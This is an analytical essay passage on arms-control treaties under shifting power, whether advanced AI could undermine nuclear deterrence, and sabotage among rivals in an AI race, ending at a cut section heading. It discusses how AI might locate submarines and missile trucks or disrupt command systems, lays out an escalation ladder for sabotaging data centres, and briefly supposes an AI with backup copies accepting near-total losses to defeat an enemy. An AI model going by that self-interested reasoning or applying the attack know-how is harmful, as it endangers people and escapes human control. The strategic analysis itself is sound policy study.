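In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their largest warships. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5 to 3. In return, the United States and Britain promised Japan not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. An American fleet would have had to fight thousands of miles from a secure harbour, so the smaller Japanese fleet was fairly safe in its own waters. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the ratio because he thought his country would lose an arms race with the United States.

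On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Its government said it could no longer accept unequal limits and wanted the same ceiling for everyone. By then Japan had improved its relative position somewhat, because it had built nearly everything the naval treaties allowed and the United States had not. But in March 1934 Congress authorised the navy to build up to its limits, so Japan could expect its position to get worse.

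Japan was therefore a weaker power that resented its terms and could not expect to dominate the other parties. Its domestic politics explain much of the timing. In the years after the attack on Prime Minister Hamaguchi, officers who rejected the limits pushed aside those who had negotiated them, the army seized Manchuria, and Japan left the League of Nations.

Katō's fear proved correct. Once the limits were gone, the United States could use its much larger industry, and in 1940 Congress approved expanding the fleet by about 70 percent. Unequal limits can protect the weaker party from a worse inequality, although it may be hard to convince people who feel insulted by them.

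### The ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty fits the claim better than any other arms agreement. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against long-range missiles. Each could have 100 interceptors at each of two sites, and they later reduced the limit to one site. The reasoning was that a country with good defences might be tempted to strike first, since it would only have to stop the few enemy missiles that survived its attack. Limiting defences preserved both sides' ability to retaliate.

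By 2001 the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia's economy was roughly a thirtieth the size of America's at market exchange rates. On 13 December President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He said the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia's main response was to declare itself no longer bound by START II, an arms treaty that had never entered into force.

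Bush described a real threat. North Korea had fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in 1998, and the attacks of September 2001 had made almost any danger to American cities seem urgent. Many Republicans had also disliked the treaty for years. President Ronald Reagan had wanted a far larger shield than Bush did but stayed in the treaty. One difference was that the Soviet Union could have answered with a large build-up, which Russia could not afford in 2001. Another was that nobody in the 1980s had a shield ready to deploy. This case doesn't show how much each of these factors mattered.

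The ABM Treaty shows that a treaty can last for years under a lopsided balance of power. It survived for a decade after the Soviet collapse, and President Bill Clinton's government defended it as a foundation of nuclear stability. Russia could still deter the United States after the US left the treaty. The United States went on to deploy 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, but Russia kept well over a thousand warheads ready to launch and began to develop new delivery systems. Unlike the Kiowa, Russia also still had something to bargain with. In May 2002, after the United States had given notice but before it left, Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed a new treaty to cut their countries' deployed warheads.

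### Two treaties that ended under parity

A treaty can break down without either party being dominant. In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. In 2014 the American government publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty. Russia denied the charge and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Romania also broke the treaty. American officials had another motive for leaving, since China had never joined and most of its land-based missiles were in the banned range.

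New START, the last treaty to limit U.S. and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ended more slowly. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits. He argued that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while NATO was seeking its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). For three years, both governments said they were still observing the limits without inspections, which suggests that neither expected to gain much from exceeding them.

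The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Donald Trump did not accept the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China. China refused to take part. Its arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". Russia wanted any wider deal to cover Britain and France.

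Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) reported that in July Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva blamed the end of the treaty on Washington's readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability". He probably meant the stored warheads that the United States could load back onto its missiles. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the envoy had good reason to blame the United States, but his account is closer to the claim about lopsided power than the American one is.

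China's rise made New START, a two-party treaty, less attractive to the United States, even though the United States and Russia still had roughly equal arsenals. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites expert estimates of about 4,000 warheads on each side, with about 1,700 of them deployed. (The deployed figure is above the treaty's limit because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.) China was expected to reach about 1,000 warheads by 2030.

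Little has replaced New START. The day after it expired, the Kremlin said that both the US and Russia saw the need for quick talks. The two countries had also agreed to restore direct contact between their armed forces. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have ended in August, but the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, doubted that any informal extension was possible. On 28 September Peskov was still saying that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

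### Treaties that outlasted a shift in power

Both the NPT and NATO survived the Soviet collapse, which changed the balance of power as much as any event since 1945. Choi (2021), in *The Post-Power Shift Effectiveness of International Security Institutions*, compares them with the Concert of Europe, the arrangement through which the great powers managed their disputes after Napoleon's defeat. The Concert worked fairly well for more than three decades, until the Crimean War.

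Choi attributes the difference to how many great powers belong to an institution and whether its rules mainly bind minor powers. A great power that has grown stronger will demand better terms and ignore the old rules if it doesn't get them. The more great powers there are, the harder it is to agree on new terms. The Concert included all of Europe's great powers and restrained all of them, so it suffered when industrial Britain rose and shared few interests with Russia. NATO has one great power, which protects the other members. The NPT has several, but its rules mainly stop minor powers from acquiring nuclear weapons.

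This explanation is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a treaty could restrain the strongest party. Choi concludes that the most effective institution would have one great power and rules that do not constrain it. On this account, the NPT and NATO survived partly because they required so little of the United States. The NPT's history fits this account, since the nuclear powers have done less to keep their promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament than any other part of the bargain.

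Three case studies cannot establish a general rule, and Choi's standard of success is generous. An institution counts as effective if its members cooperate in good faith and don't fight each other, even if they fail to solve the problem. Choi counts the NPT as effective even though North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. A simpler explanation for the treaty's survival is that most states without nuclear weapons would rather their neighbours didn't have them either, so they gain from the treaty whoever leads the world.

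### Counting the treaties that lasted

Power is always shifting, so a shift will usually have come before any treaty's failure. To know whether the shifts matter, one also has to count the treaties that lasted. Brett Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun did this for military alliances in *Premature Alliance Termination* (2006). They studied 304 two-party alliances formed between 1816 and 1989 and recorded how each one ended.

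| How the alliance ended | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A party violated or abandoned it | 105 | 34% |
| The parties renegotiated its main obligations | 75 | 25% |
| It ran its course | 47 | 16% |
| A party lost its independence to an outsider | 33 | 11% |
| Still in force in 2001, or continued under a new agreement | 44 | 15% |

For every year of each alliance, they compared each member's share of the world's military and industrial capabilities with its share at the signing. They counted a rise or fall of more than 10 percent in either member's share as a change in power, so a fall from 10 percent of the world total to 8.9 percent would qualify. They then used competing risks analysis, which estimates separately how likely an alliance is to end in each way at a given time.

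Leeds and Savun found that the risk of an alliance ending early, by violation or renegotiation, was 88 percent higher after a change in power. A 5 percent chance of ending early in a given year, for example, would rise to about 9.4 percent. Their estimates imply a larger increase for violations alone, of about 150 percent, and no clear effect on renegotiation. A major change in a member's political institutions raised the risk of an early end by 53 percent, and a new alliance with an outsider more than tripled it. Leeds and Savun warn that the figure for new alliances is probably misleading, since states may look for new allies because they already want to leave the old alliance.

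Alliances between a major and a minor power had a 59 percent lower risk of violation than those between two major or two minor powers. This contradicts the simplest version of the claim, that inequality itself destroys agreements. It fits the bargaining model better, because states that are unequal from the start can agree on terms that reflect the inequality. In that model, an agreement is at risk when the balance of power changes and its terms stay the same.

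States can also make violation less likely. Alliances that included cooperation on other matters, such as trade, had a 62 percent lower risk of violation. Alliances with a fixed term were much more likely to end in renegotiation. Formal ratification made no clear difference to the risk of violation. The published version, Leeds and Savun's *Terminating Alliances*, finds support for both Latin principles as descriptions of how states behave. Changed circumstances make states more likely to abandon their allies, but the consequences of breaking a promise hold some of them back. An earlier study, *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), found that states fulfilled about 75 percent of their alliance commitments when war came.

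These results apply only partly to agreements between rivals, because allies usually want the same thing, while the parties to an arms treaty are protecting themselves from each other. Leeds and Savun also left out pacts in which members promised only not to attack each other. They counted rises and falls in power together and could rarely tell which member was to blame for a violation, so their data can't show that the stronger side is the one that leaves. A 10 percent change is also much smaller than the shifts that worry writers on AI.

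Selection bias makes treaties look sturdier than they are. Governments are less likely to sign an agreement if they expect the other side to soon become strong enough to abandon it, so most existing treaties are between parties that thought the balance of power would last. Their survival is little evidence of what would happen to an agreement after a shift in power that nobody had planned for.

The record therefore supports a narrower claim than the one at the start, which is that a change in power makes an agreement more likely to end early. Many agreements survive such a change, and several of the famous failures had other causes. No treaty in this record involved a single controller. The closest comparison is with the Native nations after they had lost the power to resist, when only the conscience and courts of the stronger side protected them. In 1980, 103 years after Congress took the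 Black Hills, the Supreme Court upheld an award to the Sioux of more than $17 million plus interest. The Sioux have refused the money, now more than $2 billion according to Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, because they want the land back.

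## Whether advanced AI could end nuclear deterrence

Fearon argues in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AGI is unlikely to take away the protection that nuclear weapons give weak states. These weapons let a weak state make an opponent of any size regret attacking it. The Lakota lost the Black Hills after they lost the means to make the United States regret taking them. Fearon uses the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's. Before 1945 such a state would have needed a great-power ally to survive a determined attack by a major power, but North Korea's warheads now protect it from invasion with or without an ally. If Fearon is wrong about AGI, a country with a large lead in AI could gain the control over other countries that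 the United States did not get from its atomic monopoly.

### Conflict as an auction in risk

Fearon writes that before nuclear weapons, a war between major powers was like a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the dispute matters at least as much as the strength of its army.

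A state that would lose *v* by giving way and *C* in a nuclear war will accept a risk of war up to *v*/*C*. If overthrowing the North Korean government is worth 1 to Washington and it would lose 100 in a nuclear war, it will accept a risk of up to 1 percent. If Kim Jong Un would lose 90 by losing power and 100 in a war, he will accept a risk of up to 90 percent. More American tanks or factories would not change either percentage.

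Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made a similar case on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. Winter-Levy noted that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but little ability to make it do things it strongly opposes.

AI would change the auction if it lowered *C* for one side, but it would end deterrence only if it brought *C* close to zero. That would require disarming the other side in a first strike, defending almost perfectly against every means of delivery, or blocking the order to retaliate by attacking command systems.

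### Finding every submarine and launcher

Seawater blocks radar, so navies look for submarines mainly by sound. This is difficult because only low-frequency sound travels far, merchant shipping is making the ocean noisier, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. Winter-Levy thinks AI could help most with detection by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. These might include sonar, instruments that detect how a steel hull disturbs the magnetic field around it, and satellite radar that picks up slight wakes on the surface.

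The sensors would have to cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean, including waters where a rival could sabotage them. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects AI to make such projects affordable by the mid-2030s. Pimpale proposes large fleets of radar satellites, along with laser satellites that could detect a submarine up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines the satellites found.

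Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels and move at night or under cloud. AI is well suited to finding them, because satellites already collect more images than human analysts can examine. An attacker would not need to know each truck's exact location. In most public models of such an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area where the truck might be with nuclear warheads. An hour after its last sighting, a truck that can drive in any direction at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the area is only about 314 square kilometres, so better tracking could greatly reduce the number of warheads needed.

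The same geometry helps the defender, since doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area it could have reached. Other simple countermeasures include hanging netting over roads and building dummy trucks. If China had 100 missile trucks and 900 convincing dummies, an attacker who aimed two warheads at each would need 2,000 warheads, more than the United States now has deployed. At sea, a navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers or keep its submarines close to home. Fearon mentions a suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal. A state that lags in AI could do most of this, although its dummies would have to fool the leading state's software as well as its analysts.

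### Fearon on complexity, chance and testing

Fearon thinks it is more useful to ask what a superintelligence could not do than to imagine what it could. It could not break the laws of physics. It also could not predict a coin toss that an opponent makes in private, so a navy that chooses its patrol routes at random gives it no pattern to learn. An attacker would have to keep finding the submarine because it could not work out in advance where the submarine will go, though random routes won't hide a submarine that sensors can already see. No intelligence could forecast exactly how a process with many interacting parts will turn out, because it would lack most of the necessary information.

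In a disarming first strike, sensors, software, missiles and crews would all have to work almost simultaneously against submarines, trucks, bombers and buried stores of weapons. Suppose the attack has 1,000 essential steps, each independent of the others. The chance that they all succeed is about 37 percent if each step is 99.9 percent reliable, and about 90 percent if each is 99.99 percent reliable. An attacker would need to know how reliable the steps were, and would have great difficulty finding out without a full rehearsal.

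Fearon contrasts a first strike, which happens once, with air traffic control, which is also complicated but runs every day, so its operators can learn from mistakes. AI could build better simulations, but they would rest on assumptions about the opponent that nobody could check, and Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether the resulting forecasts were any good. This seems the strongest part of his argument, because even if AI solves the search problem, a president would still have to decide whether to risk many cities on a machine's estimate.

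Fearon also expects armed forces to be slow to use AI's ideas. He makes an exception to all of this for an AI that could control people's minds or blackmail a country's leaders, and admits he doesn't know what anyone could do about such an AI.

### Geist on combining sensor data

The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further than Fearon in *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), arguing that theoretical computer science gives reasons to doubt that computers can see through the confusion of war. Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), sets out two of its arguments.

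Unreliable data is one obstacle to using AI to find mobile missiles. A report of a missile truck might come from a faulty sensor or an enemy trick. An analyst needs a theory of how the enemy deceives to decide which reports to ignore, and more reports of the same doubtful quality won't provide that theory. As Geist told KBIA (2023), a bigger computer cannot make up for missing knowledge.

The other concerns the amount of computation. If each of 20 detections could be real or false, about a million different pictures of the battlefield are possible. With 300 detections, there are more possible pictures than atoms in the observable universe. More data rules out some of these pictures but also adds to the work of checking the rest. Good methods don't have to examine every combination, but Geist argues that the work can still grow faster than the available computing power, in which case the answer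 may come too late for a commander to use.

Lin points out two limits to this argument. The result applies to the worst case, and the problems on real battlefields may usually be easier. A computer can also often find an approximate answer far more quickly than a perfect one. Winter-Levy also says he might not go as far as Geist, who calls some of these problems intractable.

The limits Lin describes are a bigger problem for a nuclear attacker than they may seem. An approximate picture of enemy forces may be good enough for a tank battle, but missing one missile submarine could lead to disaster. The defender can also make the attacker's task harder by adding decoys. Lin notes that the defender can test these against its own equipment, which it knows much better than the attacker does.

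Geist therefore expects AI to be especially useful for deception. Insight Turkey describes his "fog-of-war machines" as combinations of deepfakes, false signals and radar tricks that exploit an adversary's blind spots. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that by 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything moving on the earth's surface, but armies in Ukraine have continued to use decoys to make each other waste ammunition.

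Geist's conclusion is still unsettling, because he thinks AI could have a huge effect on nuclear stability even if retaliatory forces remain safe.

### Stopping missiles in flight

A missile fired from Russia or China would reach the United States in about half an hour, travelling through space at around 20 times the speed of sound. It could release cheap decoys alongside its warheads, and the defender would have minutes to tell them apart. AI could help the defender identify the warheads, make decisions faster and perhaps design lighter interceptors. But it would have to learn from data about real decoys, and Winter-Levy expects rivals to hide or falsify that data during their missile tests.

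The cost of defence has been as big an obstacle as the physics. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs \$1 million and an interceptor costs \$10 million, so the attacker can always afford to build more missiles than the defender can stop. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to \$100,000 while a rival without good AI still paid \$1 million for each missile, the advantage would switch to the defender.

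That example needs a hundredfold saving, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make the interceptor and the missile cost the same. Even tenfold looks ambitious on the article's own evidence. Research and administration account for 50 to 70 percent of spending at two American rocket companies, so if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and parts. Pimpale reasonably responds that making expensive parts also takes a lot of mental labour, but people would still have to build and launch the hardware.

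Missile defense would also require a large number of interceptors. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, because most would be over the wrong part of the planet when it launched. Even at \$100,000 each, those interceptors would cost \$160 million. A rival could overwhelm them by firing many missiles from the same place, and it would have years to prepare while the United States deployed the system.

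A defence might need to stop only the warheads that a first strike had missed. Suppose a country has 300 warheads, a first strike destroys 95 percent of them, and the defence has a 90 percent chance of stopping each of the remaining 15. The chance of stopping all 15 is about 21 percent. If AI raised the strike's success rate to 99 percent and the defence's to 95 percent, three warheads would survive and the chance of stopping all three would be about 86 percent. Combining a first strike with a defence is more worrying than either alone. But warheads don't survive independently. If one submarine with 60 warheads escaped, the chance of stopping them all would be under 5 percent, even with the defence's success rate at 95 percent.

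States could also deliver warheads without missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that could carry a nuclear warhead thousands of miles to a coastal city. Fearon says American missile defences and the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty probably contributed to that decision. He adds that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into an opponent's cities along drug-trafficking routes. An AI that watched every border and port might catch them, but defenders would have to trust that it had caught every one.

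Fearon and Winter-Levy both cite Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian airfields as evidence that a state can smuggle weapons across a hostile border. But the drones in that attack hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, so a method that helps a weak state to retaliate could also help an attacker to destroy part of a deterrent.

### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An attacker might target the systems that detect an attack and carry the order to respond, instead of the weapons themselves. By Lalwani's count, the American network has more than 150 component systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI that found software flaws quickly could help an attacker blind early-warning systems or delay orders. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and the hardest to assess from outside.

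The usual defence is an air gap, which keeps a system physically separate from outside networks. Air gaps can fail, as when the Stuxnet virus got into an isolated Iranian nuclear plant and damaged its centrifuges. Radio links to submarines can't be air-gapped, though Fearon suggests protecting them with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib add that nuclear weapons need little modern technology. They note that the first nuclear bombs contained no computers and that missiles can run on 1950s technology.

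Governments have also planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for launching a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead, and Russia reportedly still has it. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Hacking one network would not reliably defeat all of these measures.

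Fearon expects any disruption to be temporary, so an attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A delay of a few hours could be valuable, though. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that it would give the attacker time to hunt for weapons it had missed, so it would no longer have to destroy everything all at once. But any rehearsal on the real network might look like the start of a nuclear war.

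If these defences began to look inadequate, Goldstein and Salib expect governments to take more dangerous precautions. Governments might let more officers order a launch, or build systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly sends a code to stop them. A weak state might even threaten to detonate its whole stockpile at home and cause a nuclear winter, a severe global cooling that would also harm the attacker. No missile defence could stop those detonations. Each of these measures would preserve deterrence while making an accidental catastrophe more likely.

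### Could deterrence end?

Writers who worry about AI and nuclear weapons often fail to distinguish three claims that each need different evidence: that AI will end deterrence, that it will weaken deterrence temporarily, and that leaders will believe deterrence is ending.

The claim that deterrence will end is the hardest to support, because an attacker would have to overcome every layer of defence. Fearon rejects it and concludes that an AI lead would bring limited leverage over nuclear states. He worries more about AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons or helps propagandists destroy trust. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive, but say that very rapid AI progress could change that. The Modern War Institute expects AI to speed up and distort the contest between hiders and finders without ending deterrence. Goldstein and Salib are unsure. Pimpale thinks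 a single superpower with a large AI lead might become able to strike without fear of retaliation.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a nuclear arsenal mainly gives a country time, which helps only if the country can use that time to improve its own AI and weapons. On this view, the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep adapting. Russia has many more warheads but little ability to compete in AI, so the post predicts that its economy and forces would become obsolete. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or dominate.

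The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 gives this argument some support, because tens of thousands of warheads did not hold the country together. But no foreign power took control of Russia afterwards, and its weapons still deterred attack when its economy was in ruins. An arsenal may fail to save a government from decline and still allow it to retaliate. A declining state could also buy AI systems or borrow a stronger ally's, as the post concedes.

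Rendall and colleagues object to a different part of Fearon's reasoning. Fearon doubts the value of trying to define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. Their reply concerns the danger that humans will lose control of AI. They take no side on whether AI could carry out a disarming first strike, and compare people who speculate about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

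The comparison is a good reason not to treat Fearon's conclusion as certain, but it doesn't show that such an attack is likely or what a government should do about it. Fearon answers that if AI could do anything physics allows, racing to build it first would also make little sense, since no one could trust even their own government with such power.

A leader who could disarm a rival might still choose not to. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were. American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had atomic weapons, partly because they didn't want to be the aggressor. Pimpale thinks this restraint could weaken because more accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands.

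### Could deterrence weaken for a time?

This claim has better evidence, because something similar has happened. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines. The Soviet boats were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt. According to Winter-Levy, the Americans never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, but they had a larger advantage than most people realise.

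The length of such a window depends on how quickly one side improves and how quickly the other responds. If the leader can use a new tracking method within six months and the defender needs two years to counter it, the defender is exposed for 18 months. Winter-Levy thinks software could create a longer window than hardware would. Rivals would notice millions of new ocean sensors, but they might not find out that an AI had learned to get more information from existing satellite images. But he also expects military bureaucracies to absorb any breakthrough much more slowly than engineers produce it, which would shorten the window by delaying its start.

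Views differ on whether partial success would help the leader. One view, common among academics, is that destroying 90 percent of an opponent's arsenal achieves little, since the rest could still devastate the attacker. The opposing view, which has long shaped American policy, is that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. In the auction, limiting its losses could let the leader outbid its rival. Suppose the leader would lose 5 by giving way in a regional dispute, its rival would lose 10, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. The rival would then accept a risk of war of up to 10 percent, and the leader only 5 percent. If AI reduced the leader's losses in a war to 40, it would accept a risk of up to 12.5 percent.

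This would not help the leading power much in a dispute over the rival's survival, where the rival would accept a far higher risk, but it could matter in a dispute over an island or a third country. Leaders would also have to trust the lower estimate of their losses. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike for a while, but he doubts that this would lead to a planned attack. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

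### Would leaders believe it was ending?

A state can act on a fear of losing its deterrent long before it has lost it. Russia invested in Poseidon, a weapon designed to get around American defences, even though those defences were nowhere near able to stop its arsenal. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. These cases show how states respond to threats to their deterrents, although neither was a response to advanced AI.

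Pimpale expects similar behaviour before the new systems are complete. Governments might add warheads, allow themselves less time to decide on a launch, or interfere with a rival's satellites and AI projects. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states more confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways. If so, a false report of a breakthrough could cause some of the same damage as a real one. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

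Uncertainty could also make governments more cautious. An attacker that suspects it is looking at decoys, or that its own software has been compromised, has another reason to wait. According to the Modern War Institute, deception could have either effect. The result probably depends on whether a government fears a failed attack more than it fears losing its weapons while it waits.

### States and disputes outside nuclear protection

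More than 180 countries have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that an early lead in military AI could help a state take territory from one of them. He expects AI to favour defenders once both sides have it, because attacking troops have to cross open ground under fire from more accurate weapons. But a country that falls behind may lose territory before it catches up.

An alliance with a nuclear power helps, but only if the ally is willing to risk its own cities to defend another country's. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's survival. They expect a state with a monopoly on AGI to win wars of this kind more often and perhaps to start more of them. They think that if China held that monopoly, the United States could still defend its own territory but probably could not credibly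 threaten to use nuclear weapons over the South China Sea.

A nuclear power might have trouble deterring an AI that acted for itself and had no population to protect. A reader's comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that an AI with backup copies might accept losing 99 percent of its side if the rest could rebuild after destroying its enemy. Such an AI would still need power stations, chips and machines, which a nuclear attack could destroy.

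## Preventive attack and sabotage during an AI race

The danger of a preventive attack is probably greatest when a rival's lead in AI looks as if it could become decisive and an attack could still stop it. While the lead is small, a government has little reason to attack, because the lead may never amount to much. Once the lead is decisive, an attack would fail. For example, if a government sees a 10 percent chance that its rival is about to gain lasting dominance, and an attack has an 80 percent chance of stopping it, attacking has an 8 percent chance of averting a real threat. If the figures later become 50 and 60 percent, that chance rises to 30 percent. When the rival has almost succeeded, they might be 95 and 5 percent, and the chance falls to about 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but the pattern would hold whenever evidence of a threat builds up before the means of stopping it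 disappear.

A state that had already built AGI might also attack its competitors to preserve its advantage, as Karl Mueller notes in his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. His definition of preventive attack includes cyberattacks and sabotage as well as missiles. The targets could be data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the AI models or the people who build them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

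*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals could turn this danger into a form of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". Under MAIM, any state that aggressively seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

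The clearest trigger for a preventive attack or sabotage is what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces the next generation of AI. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Rivals would have reason to fear such a project even if its owner kept control of the AI, because the owner could use it against them. If the owner lost control, the AI could endanger everyone.

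Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn nuclear deterrence, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries without overturning it. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, no state can gain a strategic monopoly. A rival might still fear subnuclear dominance enough to consider sabotage.

They expect states to begin with quiet measures and become more forceful only if those fail.

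| Step | What the attacker does | What the target might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Learns how far the project has got | Probably nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly degrades the project | Disappointing results with no clear cause |
| Open cyberattack | Disables data centres or their power supply | An obvious breakdown |
| Physical strike | Destroys data centres or power plants | An act of force |
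| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI | A conflict that has spread beyond AI |

According to the paper, physical strikes are probably unnecessary. It recommends that rivals discuss these steps in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the situation between the AI superpowers, because the means of sabotage already exist and using them requires no treaty. Large data centres stand above ground, where nothing can currently protect them from hypersonic missiles. Building them underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction or threaten other targets. In 2024 a US congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project" for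 AGI. The paper argues that satellites would easily spot such a project and that China would not wait for the United States to finish it.

This shows that states could attack each other's projects, but deterrence also requires governments to expect an attack and hold back because of it. No government is publicly known to have slowed an AI project for fear of sabotage, so the claim that MAIM is already in place seems premature.

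The paper accepts that the arrangement would need maintenance, and recommends building data centres far from cities, keeping advanced chips away from reckless regimes and letting rivals inspect each other's projects. It also advises against fortifying data centres, for the same reason the ABM Treaty limited missile defences: a state that made itself safe from sabotage would look as if it were preparing to break away.

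### Seeing a rival's progress

A state can sabotage a bid for dominance only if it notices the bid. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that the United States and China can watch each other well enough. Better algorithms, for example, can go unnoticed until a model comes out. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, and senior American officials said it surprised them. Work on AI is also spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. Governments would also have good reason to spread false information that made them look less advanced.

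Arnold describes two mistakes the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that China was racing to superintelligence, or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until too late. Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 suspicious projects are real bids, and analysts correctly flag 90 percent of those but also wrongly flag 10 percent of the rest. They would flag 18 real bids and 98 harmless projects, so only about 16 percent of alarms would be right. In the earlier bargaining example, where war did fairly little damage, a 17 percent chance of a complete loss of power was enough to justify an attack. A rational government could therefore come close to attacking over an alarm that was probably false.

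Each side would also know that the other might be making this calculation. Arnold fears a spiral in which each attacks because it expects the other to attack first. Spying could make this worse, since an agent who can check a rival's progress may also be able to steal its work, and the rival can't be sure which the agent intends.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that inspections and regular talks would reduce the risk. Their reply is a good argument for inspections, but it doesn't show that the present situation is stable, because the AI-assisted inspections that the original paper hoped for don't exist yet. Arnold worries that they may come only after progress towards superintelligence has passed critical thresholds.

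### Unclear red lines

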